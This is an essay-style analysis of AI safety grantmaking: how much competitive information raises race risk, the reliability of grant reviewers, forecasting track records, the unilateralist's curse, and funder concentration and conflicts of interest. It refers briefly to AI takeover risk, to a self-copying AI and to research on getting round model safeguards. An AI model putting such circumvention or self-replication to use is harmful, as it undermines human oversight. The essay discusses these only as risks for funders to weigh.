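If a formula gives a value above 1, the team chooses full safety. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader in the last case chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6.

The next table applies their formulas to four cases.

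| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | Disaster if nobody knows | If each knows its own | If all know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. A team that doesn't know it is behind has no special reason to gamble, and a leader that can't see a close rival doesn't panic. But once teams know their own strength, learning their rivals' strength can reduce the risk. In the bottom row, it falls from 56% to 42% because a weak team that can see it is well ahead no longer needs to cut corners.

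Today's developers know something about their own and each other's capabilities, because they can measure their own models and try out the ones their competitors release. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real teams were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be. A funder who publishes capability results now mainly changes what companies know about their competitors. Another test of a publicly available model probably changes little, but news that a rival's secret model is a month behind could make the leader rush.

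The Survival and Flourishing Fund's inspection prize raises this problem because it would bring a competitor's engineers into a laboratory before a model's release. The organisation in charge could limit what the engineers report to their employer, but they would still remember what they saw. However, Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder trust, and in their model less enmity always means less risk. An inspection that made two companies less afraid of each other might therefore reduce risk overall, even if some information leaked.

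The model also leaves out most readers of published results. It has one winner, no government, and teams that know exactly how dangerous their own shortcuts are. A real company may underestimate the danger until an outside test reveals it, and a legislature can't restrict an AI system whose abilities it doesn't know about. The argument for secrecy is therefore much stronger for the size of one company's lead than for evidence that its safeguards don't work. Funders could publish evidence about safeguards promptly, report overall trends without ranking unreleased systems, and ask testers to share sensitive comparisons only with governments.

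## Whether better-informed funders make better choices

Funders pay for information with staff time, experts' fees and delay. They get something back only when what they learn changes a decision.

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects. Project A is certain to lower risk by 1 unit. Project B has a 60% chance of lowering it by 4 units and a 40% chance of raising it by 5, perhaps because companies would use the results to build AGI faster. On average, B lowers risk by 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4 units, so a funder who knows nothing more should choose A.

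If the funder could find out beforehand whether B would work, it would choose B in 60% of cases and A in the other 40%. The average result would be 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8 units. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 1.8 units, almost twice as much as project A.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. The table shows what happens if the funder follows a test that is right 80% of the time when B is good and 80% of the time when B is bad.

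| Situation | Chance | Funder's choice | Effect on risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| B would work, and the test approves it | 48% | B | +4 |
| B would work, but the test rejects it | 12% | A | +1 |
| B would do harm, and the test rejects it | 32% | A | +1 |
| B would do harm, but the test approves it | 8% | B | −5 |

The average is now 1.96 units, so the funder gains a little over half of what perfect knowledge would have added. A less accurate test adds less, and one that is right 57% of the time adds nothing. At 55%, a funder who followed the test would average 0.91 units, less than they would get by picking A without it.

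A fairly good test can also be useless to someone who is already confident. If B had a 90% chance of working, it would be worth 3.1 units without any test. A funder who followed the 80% test would get 3.04, because the test would reject a good project more often than it caught a bad one. Investigation is most useful when the funder is unsure and a mistake would have serious consequences.

All this assumes that the funder knows how accurate its test is. In practice few funders have checked.

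### How far reviewers agree

If two reviewers give the same proposal very different scores, a funder that asks only one of them might decide differently depending on which one it asks. Heavy disagreement therefore limits how much anyone can learn from a single opinion, though agreement doesn't prove that reviewers are right, since they may share a mistake. Most of the evidence comes from public science agencies, especially the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for biomedical research.

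In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues recreated the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. The reviewers did not agree on the applications' quality in either their scores or their written comments. An application's result seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

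Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, reports that each reviewer's scores matched the number of weaknesses they found. But the reviewers didn't agree on how much a weakness should count. Two of them could list the same three faults in a proposal, and one could call it excellent and the other mediocre.

The NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications in Pier and colleagues' study, some immediately and others after revision, so the reviewers were trying to separate good proposals from very good ones. In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee examined the effect of comparing only strong proposals, using 72 applications to a different biomedical programme, each scored by three people. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications. Across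 all 72, a single reviewer's reliability was 0.37 or 0.43, depending on the statistical method. When they kept only the top-scoring applications, reliability was low and sometimes exactly zero. Reviewers may therefore be able to recognise a bad proposal despite Pier and colleagues' result.

One reviewer's opinion is weak evidence, even across whole pools of applications. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) cite single-reviewer reliabilities of 0.17 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation, 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund and 0.29 at a Norwegian funder. Researchers usually want at least 0.75, and at these levels a funder would need between 6 and 15 reviewers per application to reach that.

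If the two people who decide a typical Coefficient Giving grant were only as consistent as the Austrian reviewers, and judged independently, their combined reliability would be about 0.41. It is probably higher, because grantmakers can interview applicants and call their former colleagues, while most scientific reviewers only read a proposal.

Hesselberg and colleagues also analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders, and found average reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65. Only about 3% of the disagreement came from reviewers who were consistently harsh or lenient, so replacing the harshest reviewers would hardly reduce it. Reviewers who examined an application in depth disagreed slightly less than others. Outside specialists disagreed slightly more, which surprised the researchers.

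*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* measures how often pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application's score was good enough for funding. They agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best ones, and more expert pairs agreed no more often. A funder of AI safety research who hires a better-qualified adviser may learn about a flaw that everyone else missed, but shouldn't expect the advisers to agree more.

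Some programmes report much more agreement between reviewers. According to *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, experts assessing applications to a European Union research scheme agreed closely even before meeting to discuss them. This may be partly because the proposals were of high quality. If nearly every proposal gets a high score, the scores will be close together even when reviewers would rank the proposals differently.

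Hesselberg and colleagues warn against treating all disagreement among reviewers as error. Reviewers who always agree may be too alike to notice one another's mistakes. For example, a funder could get high reliability by hiring five people who had trained under the same professor.

### Whether scores predict results

Reviewers can agree and still choose badly, so it's more useful to know whether the projects they like turn out well than whether they agree. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes two attempts to find out. They used much of the same data, but their results seem at first to contradict each other.

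One analysis covered about 130,000 grants that the NIH had funded. Grants whose peer-review scores were one standard deviation worse tended to produce 14% fewer later patents and 19% fewer papers with a high impact, and other researchers cited their results 15% less often. The pattern held among applicants with similar records, so the reviewers seem to have learned something from the proposals that they couldn't have learned from a CV.

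Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, then reanalyzed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%. Within that group, the scores predicted productivity poorly. If two grants differed in productivity, the more productive one would have had the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Reviewers may be able to recognise the best 2% of proposals and the clearly weak ones, but have little idea how to rank those in between. Funding agencies often draw the line somewhere between the top 10% and the top 20%, where the scores are least informative. Reviewers' apparent success in picking out the very best proposals could also partly reflect fame, since famous scientists get both good scores and many citations.

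If a funder's test for project B were only 54% accurate, it would fall below the 57% needed to be worth using. The 54% figure doesn't measure quite the same thing as that test's accuracy, however.

Safety funders face an extra problem because citation counts are a poor measure of a paper's effect on risk. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has been very influential, but researchers still disagree about whether it made the world safer. A grantmaker could become very good at predicting which papers will be influential without getting any better at predicting which will prevent harm. Even in ordinary science, there is little evidence on what grant review achieves, according to a review by Cochrane (a network that assesses medical evidence) that is cited in *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*.

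### The grantmaking.ai round

Open funding rounds in AI safety reject most applicants. Grantmaking.ai funded 33 of its 581 applications in 2026, just under 6%. Britain's AI Security Institute says it funded 60 of more than 800 applications in the first round of its Alignment Project. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the blog Astral Codex Ten's general small-grants programme funded 42 of 654 applications and turned some good ideas away because nobody could examine them in enough depth.

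These success rates are in the range where NIH scores are least informative. The comparison may be too pessimistic, since an open call in a young field probably attracts a wider range of quality than the NIH does, and reviewers are good at rejecting the weakest applications, though choosing among the rest is harder.

At grantmaking.ai, the choice of what to fund was among the 91 applications its reviewers endorsed. Brooks (2026), in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, names three reviewers: Gavin Leech, a co-founder of the research firm Arb; Ryan Kidd, who runs the MATS training programme; and Marcus Abramovitch, a professional trader and donor. They could give each successful applicant between $5,000 and $50,000. The organisers also set aside $100,000 for those who wrote the best comments on other people's applications to regrant as they chose.

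The round funded 33 of the 91 projects that reviewers endorsed, with grants averaging about $30,000. Funding all 91 at that rate would have cost about $2.8 million.

The three reviewers could see one another's scores, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate opinions would have been. A reader of Brooks's announcement worried that the first few comments, or names the reviewers recognised, would sway them, and suggested collecting everyone's opinion privately before the discussion. Brooks replied that the team had considered hiding the scores but decided against it for that round.

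It is too early to tell whether the reviewers chose well. But most of the applications are public, and *We're building grantmaking.ai* lists learning from what gets funded as one reason for publishing them. In two years, somebody could check how both the 33 and the 58 had done. If the unfunded projects had found money elsewhere and done just as well, the reviewers' final choice would have added little.

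Pier's team has proposed a modified lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. A lottery would make such a comparison much cleaner. If grantmaking.ai had drawn its 33 winners at random from the 91, it could later have checked whether higher-scoring winners did better than lower-scoring ones. But a lottery ignores what the reviewers know about the finalists, so a funder might use it for only a fifth of the budget and learn from the results.

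### Reviews of past grants

Few AI safety funders have published a systematic review of their own decisions. The forecaster Nuño Sempere published an outside review, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees: How did they do?* (2021), in which he used public information to judge each of 23 grants, worth about $800,000, that the Long-Term Future Fund had made at least two years earlier.

| Sempere's judgement | Grants |
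|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 |
| As successful as expected | 5 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 |
| Too little information to judge | 6 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If the six grants with unclear outcomes had also gone well, the figure would be 74%. That is a wide range for judging the fund's managers, and those six grants accounted for more than a third of the money.

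Sempere worked mostly alone and didn't interview the recipients, which made the review easier to do, but he must have missed some successes as a result. He also judged projects against expectations, so a fund that expected little could score well. And he had no rejected applicants to compare them with, so he couldn't tell whether a fund with a respectable success rate had turned away better projects.

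The funders' own reviews are less systematic. In Manifold Markets' *Austin's Scores*, Manifund founder Austin Chen reviewed a round in which investors bid to back projects. He thought three projects had produced almost all the value. At the start, he had found one very promising, dismissed another as too geeky, and thought the third, a news site based on forecasts, looked like a scam. He judged that the investors, including himself, were "not very" good at picking winners.

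When a few projects produce most of the value, a funder learns very little from an average success rate. Suppose a fund makes 100 grants, 97 of them worth 1 unit each and three worth 100 each. A grantmaker who avoids every failure but misses two of the three big successes loses about half the total value. It would take many rounds of grants to distinguish that grantmaker from an unlucky one.

Richardson, in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, gives a more encouraging case. In late 2023 four of Manifund's regrantors gave $143,200 to the researchers who became Timaeus, the team's first funding. Richardson thinks it brought their research forward by months. One of the regrantors, Evan Hubinger, had already mentored the team's leader, Jesse Hoogland, which gave him private knowledge that a panel of strangers wouldn't have had. But Richardson, who had just joined Manifund, picked the grant as one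 of its successes and called the review "low-confidence hot takes".

Recipients' own reports are also an imperfect guide to how grants turned out. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* collected reports from recipients up to three years after they were paid, but many did not reply, partly because the request went to their spam folders. Recipients whose projects failed may be less likely to reply, so the replies probably make the grants look more successful than they were overall. Larger funders could require a final report, but they would still have to decide whether to believe it. Open Philanthropy wrote its review questions for the OpenAI grant in advance, but people still disagree about the answers.

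### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Forecasts are easier to judge than grants because anyone can check them when the date arrives. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, organised forecasts of how well the best AI models would do on standard tests by June 2022. The forecasters expected the best model to solve about 13% of competition mathematics problems in one test, and it solved 50%. On a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, they expected a score of 57%, and the best model got 68%. Steinhardt reported the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022).

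The Forecasting Research Institute had a similar experience with its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events). The AI specialists gave an AI about a 9% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it about 2%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025.

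The specialists did better than the superforecasters here, but both groups expected much slower progress than occurred. A funder who had relied on either would have overestimated the time available to train researchers.

Forecasts of AI progress have been wrong in both directions, which makes the error harder to correct. Forecasts from 2021 were too pessimistic, but in 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Someone who adjusts for the 2021 error by expecting faster progress could end up too optimistic, as Simon was.

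It's also unclear how far skill at predicting test scores carries over to predicting danger. In the 2022 tournament, the median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. The specialists' better performance on the Olympiad question counts slightly in their favour, but it is evidence about how well they predict AI progress, not whether a very capable AI would turn on people. Funders will have made their grants long before anyone can score the extinction forecasts.

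### Two reviews that cut AI research

Twice in the last century, governments asked experts whether a branch of AI deserved its funding, got a discouraging answer and acted on it.

In 1964 American agencies funding machine translation research asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess it. The academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Labs. The government had spent about $20 million by then, much of it in the hope of reading Soviet science quickly. The committee found machine translation less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and slower once an editor had corrected the output. It also found no shortage of human translators. In its 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, the committee saw no "immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

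The committee recommended basic research in computational linguistics and practical tools to help human translators. Agencies paid more attention to the criticism than to the recommendations, and American funding for machine translation nearly disappeared for more than a decade.

In Britain, the Science Research Council relied on an independent opinion from one man, Sir James Lighthill, a distinguished applied mathematician who did not work on AI. In *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973), he accepted the value of industrial automation and of using computers to study the brain, but thought the work meant to join the two, such as building general-purpose robots, had achieved very little. He blamed much of this failure on the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must search grows so fast that a method that works on a toy problem becomes hopeless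 on a real one. The council published replies from AI researchers alongside his survey, but support for AI shrank to a few universities until the government launched the Alvey computing programme in 1983.

Both reports were mostly right about the state of the research. Machine translation was poor in 1966, and the combinatorial explosion was a real obstacle. The reports were much less reliable about what the research might eventually achieve, which nobody could test. ALPAC also focused on the American government's need for translation. Canada, which had to publish in two languages, was translating its weather forecasts by machine by the end of the 1970s.

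Machine translation later mattered far beyond translation. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 and first tested it on translating English into German and French. A funder who wants useful AI would count the cuts of 1966 as a serious mistake. One who fears AGI might be glad of any delay they caused, though the delay may have been small, since statistical methods had to wait for faster computers and large collections of text. Better information about the research wouldn't have settled that disagreement, because the two funders want different things.

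### The unilateralist's curse

ALPAC and Lighthill advised agencies that controlled most of their countries' funding for the field, so one negative verdict could stop a line of research. Private donors in AI safety have the opposite problem. If any of them can pay for a project alone, a bad project can go ahead when just one donor wrongly thinks it is good.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose a project would do slightly more harm than good, and five sensible, well-meaning funders each estimate its value with some error. Four may correctly judge that it is harmful, but the fifth overestimates its value enough to fund it.

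Suppose, for example, that each funder's error follows a bell curve centred on zero, and that the project's true value is one standard deviation below zero. A single funder will wrongly think it beneficial 16% of the time. The chance that all five reject it is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42%, so at least one of them backs it 58% of the time. With ten funders, the figure is 82%.

Requiring agreement lowers this risk but also blocks good projects. The table compares the harmful project with one that would do as much good as the first would do harm, with a true value one standard deviation above zero.

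| Rule for five funders | Harmful project goes ahead | Beneficial project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can fund it | 58% | almost 100% |
| At least two must approve | 18% | 99.7% |
| At least three must approve | 3% | 97% |
| All five must approve | 0.01% | 42% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 99% |

Asking for a second approval removes more than two-thirds of the danger and loses almost no opportunities. Requiring unanimity is nearly as bad as having no rule, because it stops more than half of the good projects.

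The calculation assumes that the funders make mistakes independently. AI safety funders share advisers, read the same forums and often know the same applicants, so they make some of the same mistakes. If they made all the same mistakes, five funders would be no more likely than one to back the harmful project, but requiring a second approval would provide no protection.

The curse also applies only to projects that could do real harm. A funder that backs a useless project loses only the grant money. Five funders with different tastes will probably find more good projects than one committee would. Two of the three successes in Chen's round had looked bad to him, and a rule requiring his approval would have stopped both. It makes sense to let one person approve a $10,000 course for new researchers, but to get more opinions on a project that would publish a way around AI models' safeguards.

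A funder can correct for the unilateralist's curse without a formal rule. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that a funder who is about to act alone should first ask why the others haven't. Their inaction is evidence that funding the project is a mistake only if they studied it and turned it down. A donor therefore needs to know who has already looked at a project and why they said no, but funders seldom publish this information.

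### Sharing information without copying opinions

Funders could pool what they know, but discussion can produce agreement without improving accuracy. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement in the NIH simulations on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. Afterward, agreement among members of the same panel was 0.67, but agreement between panels that had discussed the same applications was −0.05, no better than chance.

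This means that an applicant's result may still depend largely on chance, even when the panel is confident and its members agree. It also suggests that funders should share facts separately from their judgments. All of them benefit from knowing that a team's last project collapsed or that another laboratory has already tried the experiment, but if one funder also announces that it rates the team 3 out of 10, the others may simply copy the score. Funders could write down their own estimates first, then exchange facts and revise. Keeping both versions would let them check later whether the discussion helped.

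AI offers a cheaper way to get extra opinions. Stanford Impact Labs, which funds social science research, tried an AI system on more than 200 past applications. According to its *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*, the system was as good as generalist reviewers at identifying the proposals that had won funding. It ranked a whole pool in two days for about $200, compared with roughly $3,000 for the usual process. But the test measured agreement with earlier human decisions, including the bad ones. Running the same model ten times wouldn't give a funder ten separate opinions either, because the model would tend to repeat its mistakes.

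The Survival and Flourishing Fund already gets outside opinions on disputed grants from an advisory panel of nine organisations. According to Survival and Flourishing Corp's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), each organisation answers positive, negative or abstain, and can add comments. The company that runs the fund usually tells the evaluators the number of positive and negative answers, but only its staff and the funders see which organisation said what.

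Using the panel only for disputed grants is sensible, since a second opinion is most useful when the decision is close and a mistake could do damage. Nine organisations should also catch many errors that one would miss, but they will catch fewer if they think alike. They may do so, because the company invited organisations it had previously recommended for funding or worked with. The organisations may also be competing with the applicants for money. Confidentiality lets them criticise an applicant frankly, but prevents the evaluators from discounting a rival's objection.

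An applicant the company turns down can still go to another donor. To protect against the curse, several large funders would have to tell one another about serious objections before paying. That would give a few organisations something close to a veto over the field, and the table shows how many good projects a veto can stop. A more modest version would only require a funder to hear the objection and answer it in writing.

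### Reviewing risks before the money arrives

Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox proposed a much stricter check in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013). They wanted boards of AI experts to review research proposals, as similar boards do for medical experiments on people. A board would decide whether each project concerned AI for a limited task or might lead to AGI. Funders would restrict or refuse support for projects that could lead to uncontrolled AGI, except for research on safety and control.

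The medical comparison has a weakness. A hospital board can usually see who might be hurt, because the patients are taking part in the experiment. An AI board would have to guess what other people would later do with the result, which is hard. In 2017, for example, a board would have seen the transformer as a faster way to translate German, and would very likely have put it among the limited tasks. The exception for safety research would also have let through the disputed work on human feedback. Google also paid for the transformer itself and didn't need a grant.

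A board would do better with projects whose dangers are visible from the start, such as an attempt to build an AI that copies itself between computers. It could also follow research as it developed, and reassess it when a method for a limited task began to work on other tasks. But its judgements would be as uncertain as those of other expert reviewers, and because it could refuse funding, its mistakes would be harder to correct.

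Stanford University tried a gentler approach, which Michael Bernstein and colleagues describe in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021). Researchers who won grants from the university's institute for human-centred AI couldn't receive the money until they had completed an ethics review. They wrote a statement of the harm their project might do to society and how they would reduce it. A panel of academics from several disciplines read the statement and asked for changes where it saw gaps. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, misuse, and unrepresentative data.

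After a year, everyone who answered the researchers' survey was willing to go through the process again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. The survey was small, so the true share could plausibly be from 37% to 77%. Respondents also had some reason to speak favorably of the process because their funding had just depended on it, and the design changes may not have made the projects safer.

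The Stanford review avoids one difficulty of the 2013 proposal, because the panel doesn't have to sort projects into safe and dangerous. The review has the people who know a project best think about misuse while they can still change the plan. This does little about a researcher who wants to build AGI and sees no danger in it, but it could help a safety team that hasn't considered whether its new training method would also make a better product. The team might then agree to show its results to a few other laboratories before publishing.

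An AI safety funder could try the same review cheaply and learn more than Stanford did. It could review a random half of its approved projects, then ask outside experts to compare the final plans without telling them which projects had been reviewed.

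## Whether a few donors and AI wealth bias the field

A funder can review proposals carefully and still miss good projects in areas it has decided not to support. When one funder supplies most of the money, those projects may have no other source of funding. A second worry has grown during 2026, as more of the money for studying AI's dangers comes from people and foundations that own shares in AI companies.

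### One funder's share

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (2025) that more than half of philanthropic AI safety money came from Good Ventures, the foundation that Coefficient Giving advises. Todd had recently been an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Adding up Manifund's estimates for each funder gives a more recent figure.

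| | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Total for all listed funders | $566M | $1.85B |
| Coefficient's share | 72% | 54% |
| Coefficient's share, leaving out the OpenAI Foundation | 72% | 62% |
| Share of the three largest funders | 89% | 78% |

Todd's "more than half" is only a minimum, so these figures don't prove that the field became more concentrated after Todd wrote. The fall to 54% depends on other funders reaching their targets. If they all gave half of what Manifund expects, Coefficient's share would be 70%. The totals leave out governments, companies' own safety research and many small donors.

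Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient's money, is also paying for 46% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. He planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. These gifts make the field more dependent on his fortune, but other people evaluate the applications, so the field relies less on Coefficient's judgement.

### How a large funder shapes a field

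According to Todd, Good Ventures had recently stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems could be sentient, outreach to high-school students, and the rationality community, a network that includes Lightcone and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He guessed that organisations in the areas Good Ventures avoided had access to only about 25% of the available philanthropic money.

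He estimates that these organisations had to offer 1.5 to 3 times as much benefit per dollar as others to win funding in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round. If an ordinary project needed to offer 10 units of benefit per $100,000, one in an abandoned area needed 15 to 30. A donor who moved $100,000 from the weakest funded ordinary project to the best rejected one in an abandoned area could therefore gain up to 20 units. This is one evaluator's estimate, but it explains why a small donor might do more good by funding areas the largest donor doesn't.

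Some gaps have causes other than a funder's opinions. American foundations can't pay for political campaigns, and Todd reports that many think tanks outside the United States don't want to appear influenced by an American organisation. Gaps can also close. The Foundation for American Innovation, one of the think tanks on Todd's list, later won a recommendation from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Moskovitz now gives through a platform that Lightcone runs.

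Self-censorship is harder to detect, because a researcher who decides not to publish a criticism leaves no record of it. But Todd says that organisations eligible for Good Ventures' money often get 80% of their funding from it. If one of them has a budget of $2 million, its other donors give $400,000 and would have to give five times as much to replace Good Ventures, so its director has good reason to stay on friendly terms with Good Ventures.

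The Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant over the recipient's public statements, which it described as contrary to its values. The fund may have been right to object, but the withdrawal may also have made others more careful about what they say. Recipients who don't know which statements a funder would object to may avoid saying anything controversial.

Some recipients also publish criticism of their funders. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* discloses that Coefficient is the publication's primary funder. The article nonetheless reports an accusation by Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, that Coefficient denies her group money "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Her accusation is not evidence of Coefficient's motives, since Coefficient could have turned PauseAI US down for many other reasons.

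Funders also influence who becomes an expert. Alexander Berger told Semafor that regulators might one day hire the specialists whom philanthropy supports now. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, he wrote in 2024 that without his organisation's AI grantees, fewer people with AI experience would have been ready to help after ChatGPT appeared. Supporters would see this as sensible preparation, while critics could object that one foundation's staff had helped choose the people whom governments would consult. Funders hire from one another too. Jacob Trefethen left Coefficient to lead the OpenAI Foundation's work on disease, and the head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme moved to the same foundation.

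People may also agree with a funder without pressure, because they came into the field through the same groups. Transformer reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. Many of the organisations that monitor Anthropic employ people with similar views, who may miss the same dangers as its staff.

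Coefficient has acknowledged that its share of the field's funding is a problem, and has asked other funders to correct its blind spots. It also invites funders who can give more than $250,000 a year to donate through its own funds. A new donor who does so makes the field less dependent on Moskovitz's money, but the same grantmakers still decide where the money goes. Someone who wants to correct Coefficient's mistakes has to choose at least some grants independently.

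### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

A recipient can also suffer when its funder runs out of money. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, launched the Future Fund in February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety. By September the fund had reported about $160 million in grants and investments. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promises.

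Organisations that had planned around the promised grants had to find other money or cut back. Those that had already received grants risked having to return the money, because the bankrupt company could try to recover it for its creditors. Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that then housed 80,000 Hours and other effective altruism projects, agreed to repay $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

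Gifts from Anthropic's staff should be safer from clawbacks. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics and has written about the expected wave of donations, told Transformer that nobody would claw back gifts of legitimately earned shares, even if the AI industry collapsed. But pledged shares can lose value before a charity can spend the money. If a charity hires 20 people expecting $10 million in shares and the price falls by 70%, it will have $3 million to pay them.

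Several donors whose wealth comes from AI would protect a recipient less than several donors whose wealth is unrelated. A fall in AI share prices could reduce the wealth of Anthropic's founders, its employees and the OpenAI Foundation at the same time. An accident serious enough to make governments restrict AI could cause such a fall, and safety researchers might then lose funding just when governments most wanted their help. The Next Web points out that the money comes from the same few companies, whether founders, employees or company budgets provide it.

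### Anthropic's founders and staff

Anthropic has listed its shares on the stock market at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story, says that the seven co-founders plan to give away 80% of their stakes, worth $112 billion at the listing price. In March 2026, Transformer valued the same pledge at about $38 billion, using February's valuation of $380 billion. Semafor reported that OpenAI was also expected to list in 2026, but the WFTV story treats further listings as still to come.

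If the founders spent 1% of their pledge on AI safety each year, they would give about as much as Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. But they may prefer other causes. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, links the pledge to a letter in which Dario Amodei warned that extreme concentration of wealth could "break society". Someone with that concern might well spend more on poverty than on alignment research. The founders could also change their minds, as donors who make public pledges sometimes do.

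Reuters' *Factbox-Anthropic's public benefit fund* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself will also commit 5% of its shares to a new fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation. An organisation that investigates Anthropic would have more reason for caution if the company's managers chose the grants than if an independent board did.

Anthropic's 5,300 employees are another source of funding, though many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The company matches employees' gifts with its own shares. It also works with providers of donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity. Employees can't take back shares they put into such an account, but they can later recommend grants from it.

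American tax law encourages people to donate shares rather than cash. If an employee owns $1 million of shares that cost almost nothing and would owe 20% tax on the gain, selling them first would leave about $800,000 for charity. Donating them directly gives the charity the full $1 million, and the employee can also deduct that amount from taxable income, within certain limits. The public therefore helps pay for grants that a small group of AI company insiders will choose. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire* reports that several members of Congress are worried about the lost revenue.

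Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, has estimated that leading American AI companies could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, annual giving would be $37 billion. One-twentieth of that $37 billion would match everything the funders on Manifund's list expect to give to AI safety in 2026. The estimate depends on share prices and on donors keeping their promises, so the true figure could be far lower.

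### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is more closely tied to an AI company than any of these donors, because it helps govern OpenAI. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of the new company and kept the power to appoint its directors. It also promised $25 billion for health and AI resilience.

By June 2026 the foundation planned to commit more than $1 billion over the next year across all its programmes. According to Inside Philanthropy figures cited by Manifund, it had announced seven commitments totalling $815 million by late September and had paid out nearly $200 million. Payments are lower than the target partly because the target counts grant agreements rather than cash.

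The conflict of interest is easy to see in the area the foundation calls AI model safety. Suppose it pays an outside group to test leading models, and the group finds a flaw in OpenAI's that reduces the company's value by $100 billion. With a 26% stake, the foundation would lose $26 billion on paper, 200 times the $130 million in AI resilience grants it was finalising in June. It would also have less to spend on curing diseases, so even a selfless manager might hesitate to fund that test.

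However, the OpenAI Foundation is the only donor that can appoint OpenAI's directors. If it took an unwelcome test result seriously, it could tell the company to delay a release. Open Philanthropy could not have done that with its one board seat in 2017. If the foundation published a list of its safety grants, outsiders could at least see whether it pays anyone to examine OpenAI's own models.

### Whether AI donors will spare the companies

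Critics expect donors from AI companies to favour charities that don't threaten those companies. Transformer quotes one who thinks such donors will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer predicts that PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which want to stop the development of more powerful AI, will receive little of the new money. Groups that test models, study alignment or write rules that companies can accept should receive much more.

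Some of those groups may also review Anthropic's work. The company's safety policy of February 2026 recommends that developers have independent organisations check their safety claims, and requires that these organisations have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's development, now works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei. They were engaged when he arranged the 2017 grant to OpenAI. He has pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the non-profits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer that owns no Anthropic shares could therefore still depend on donations from people who do.

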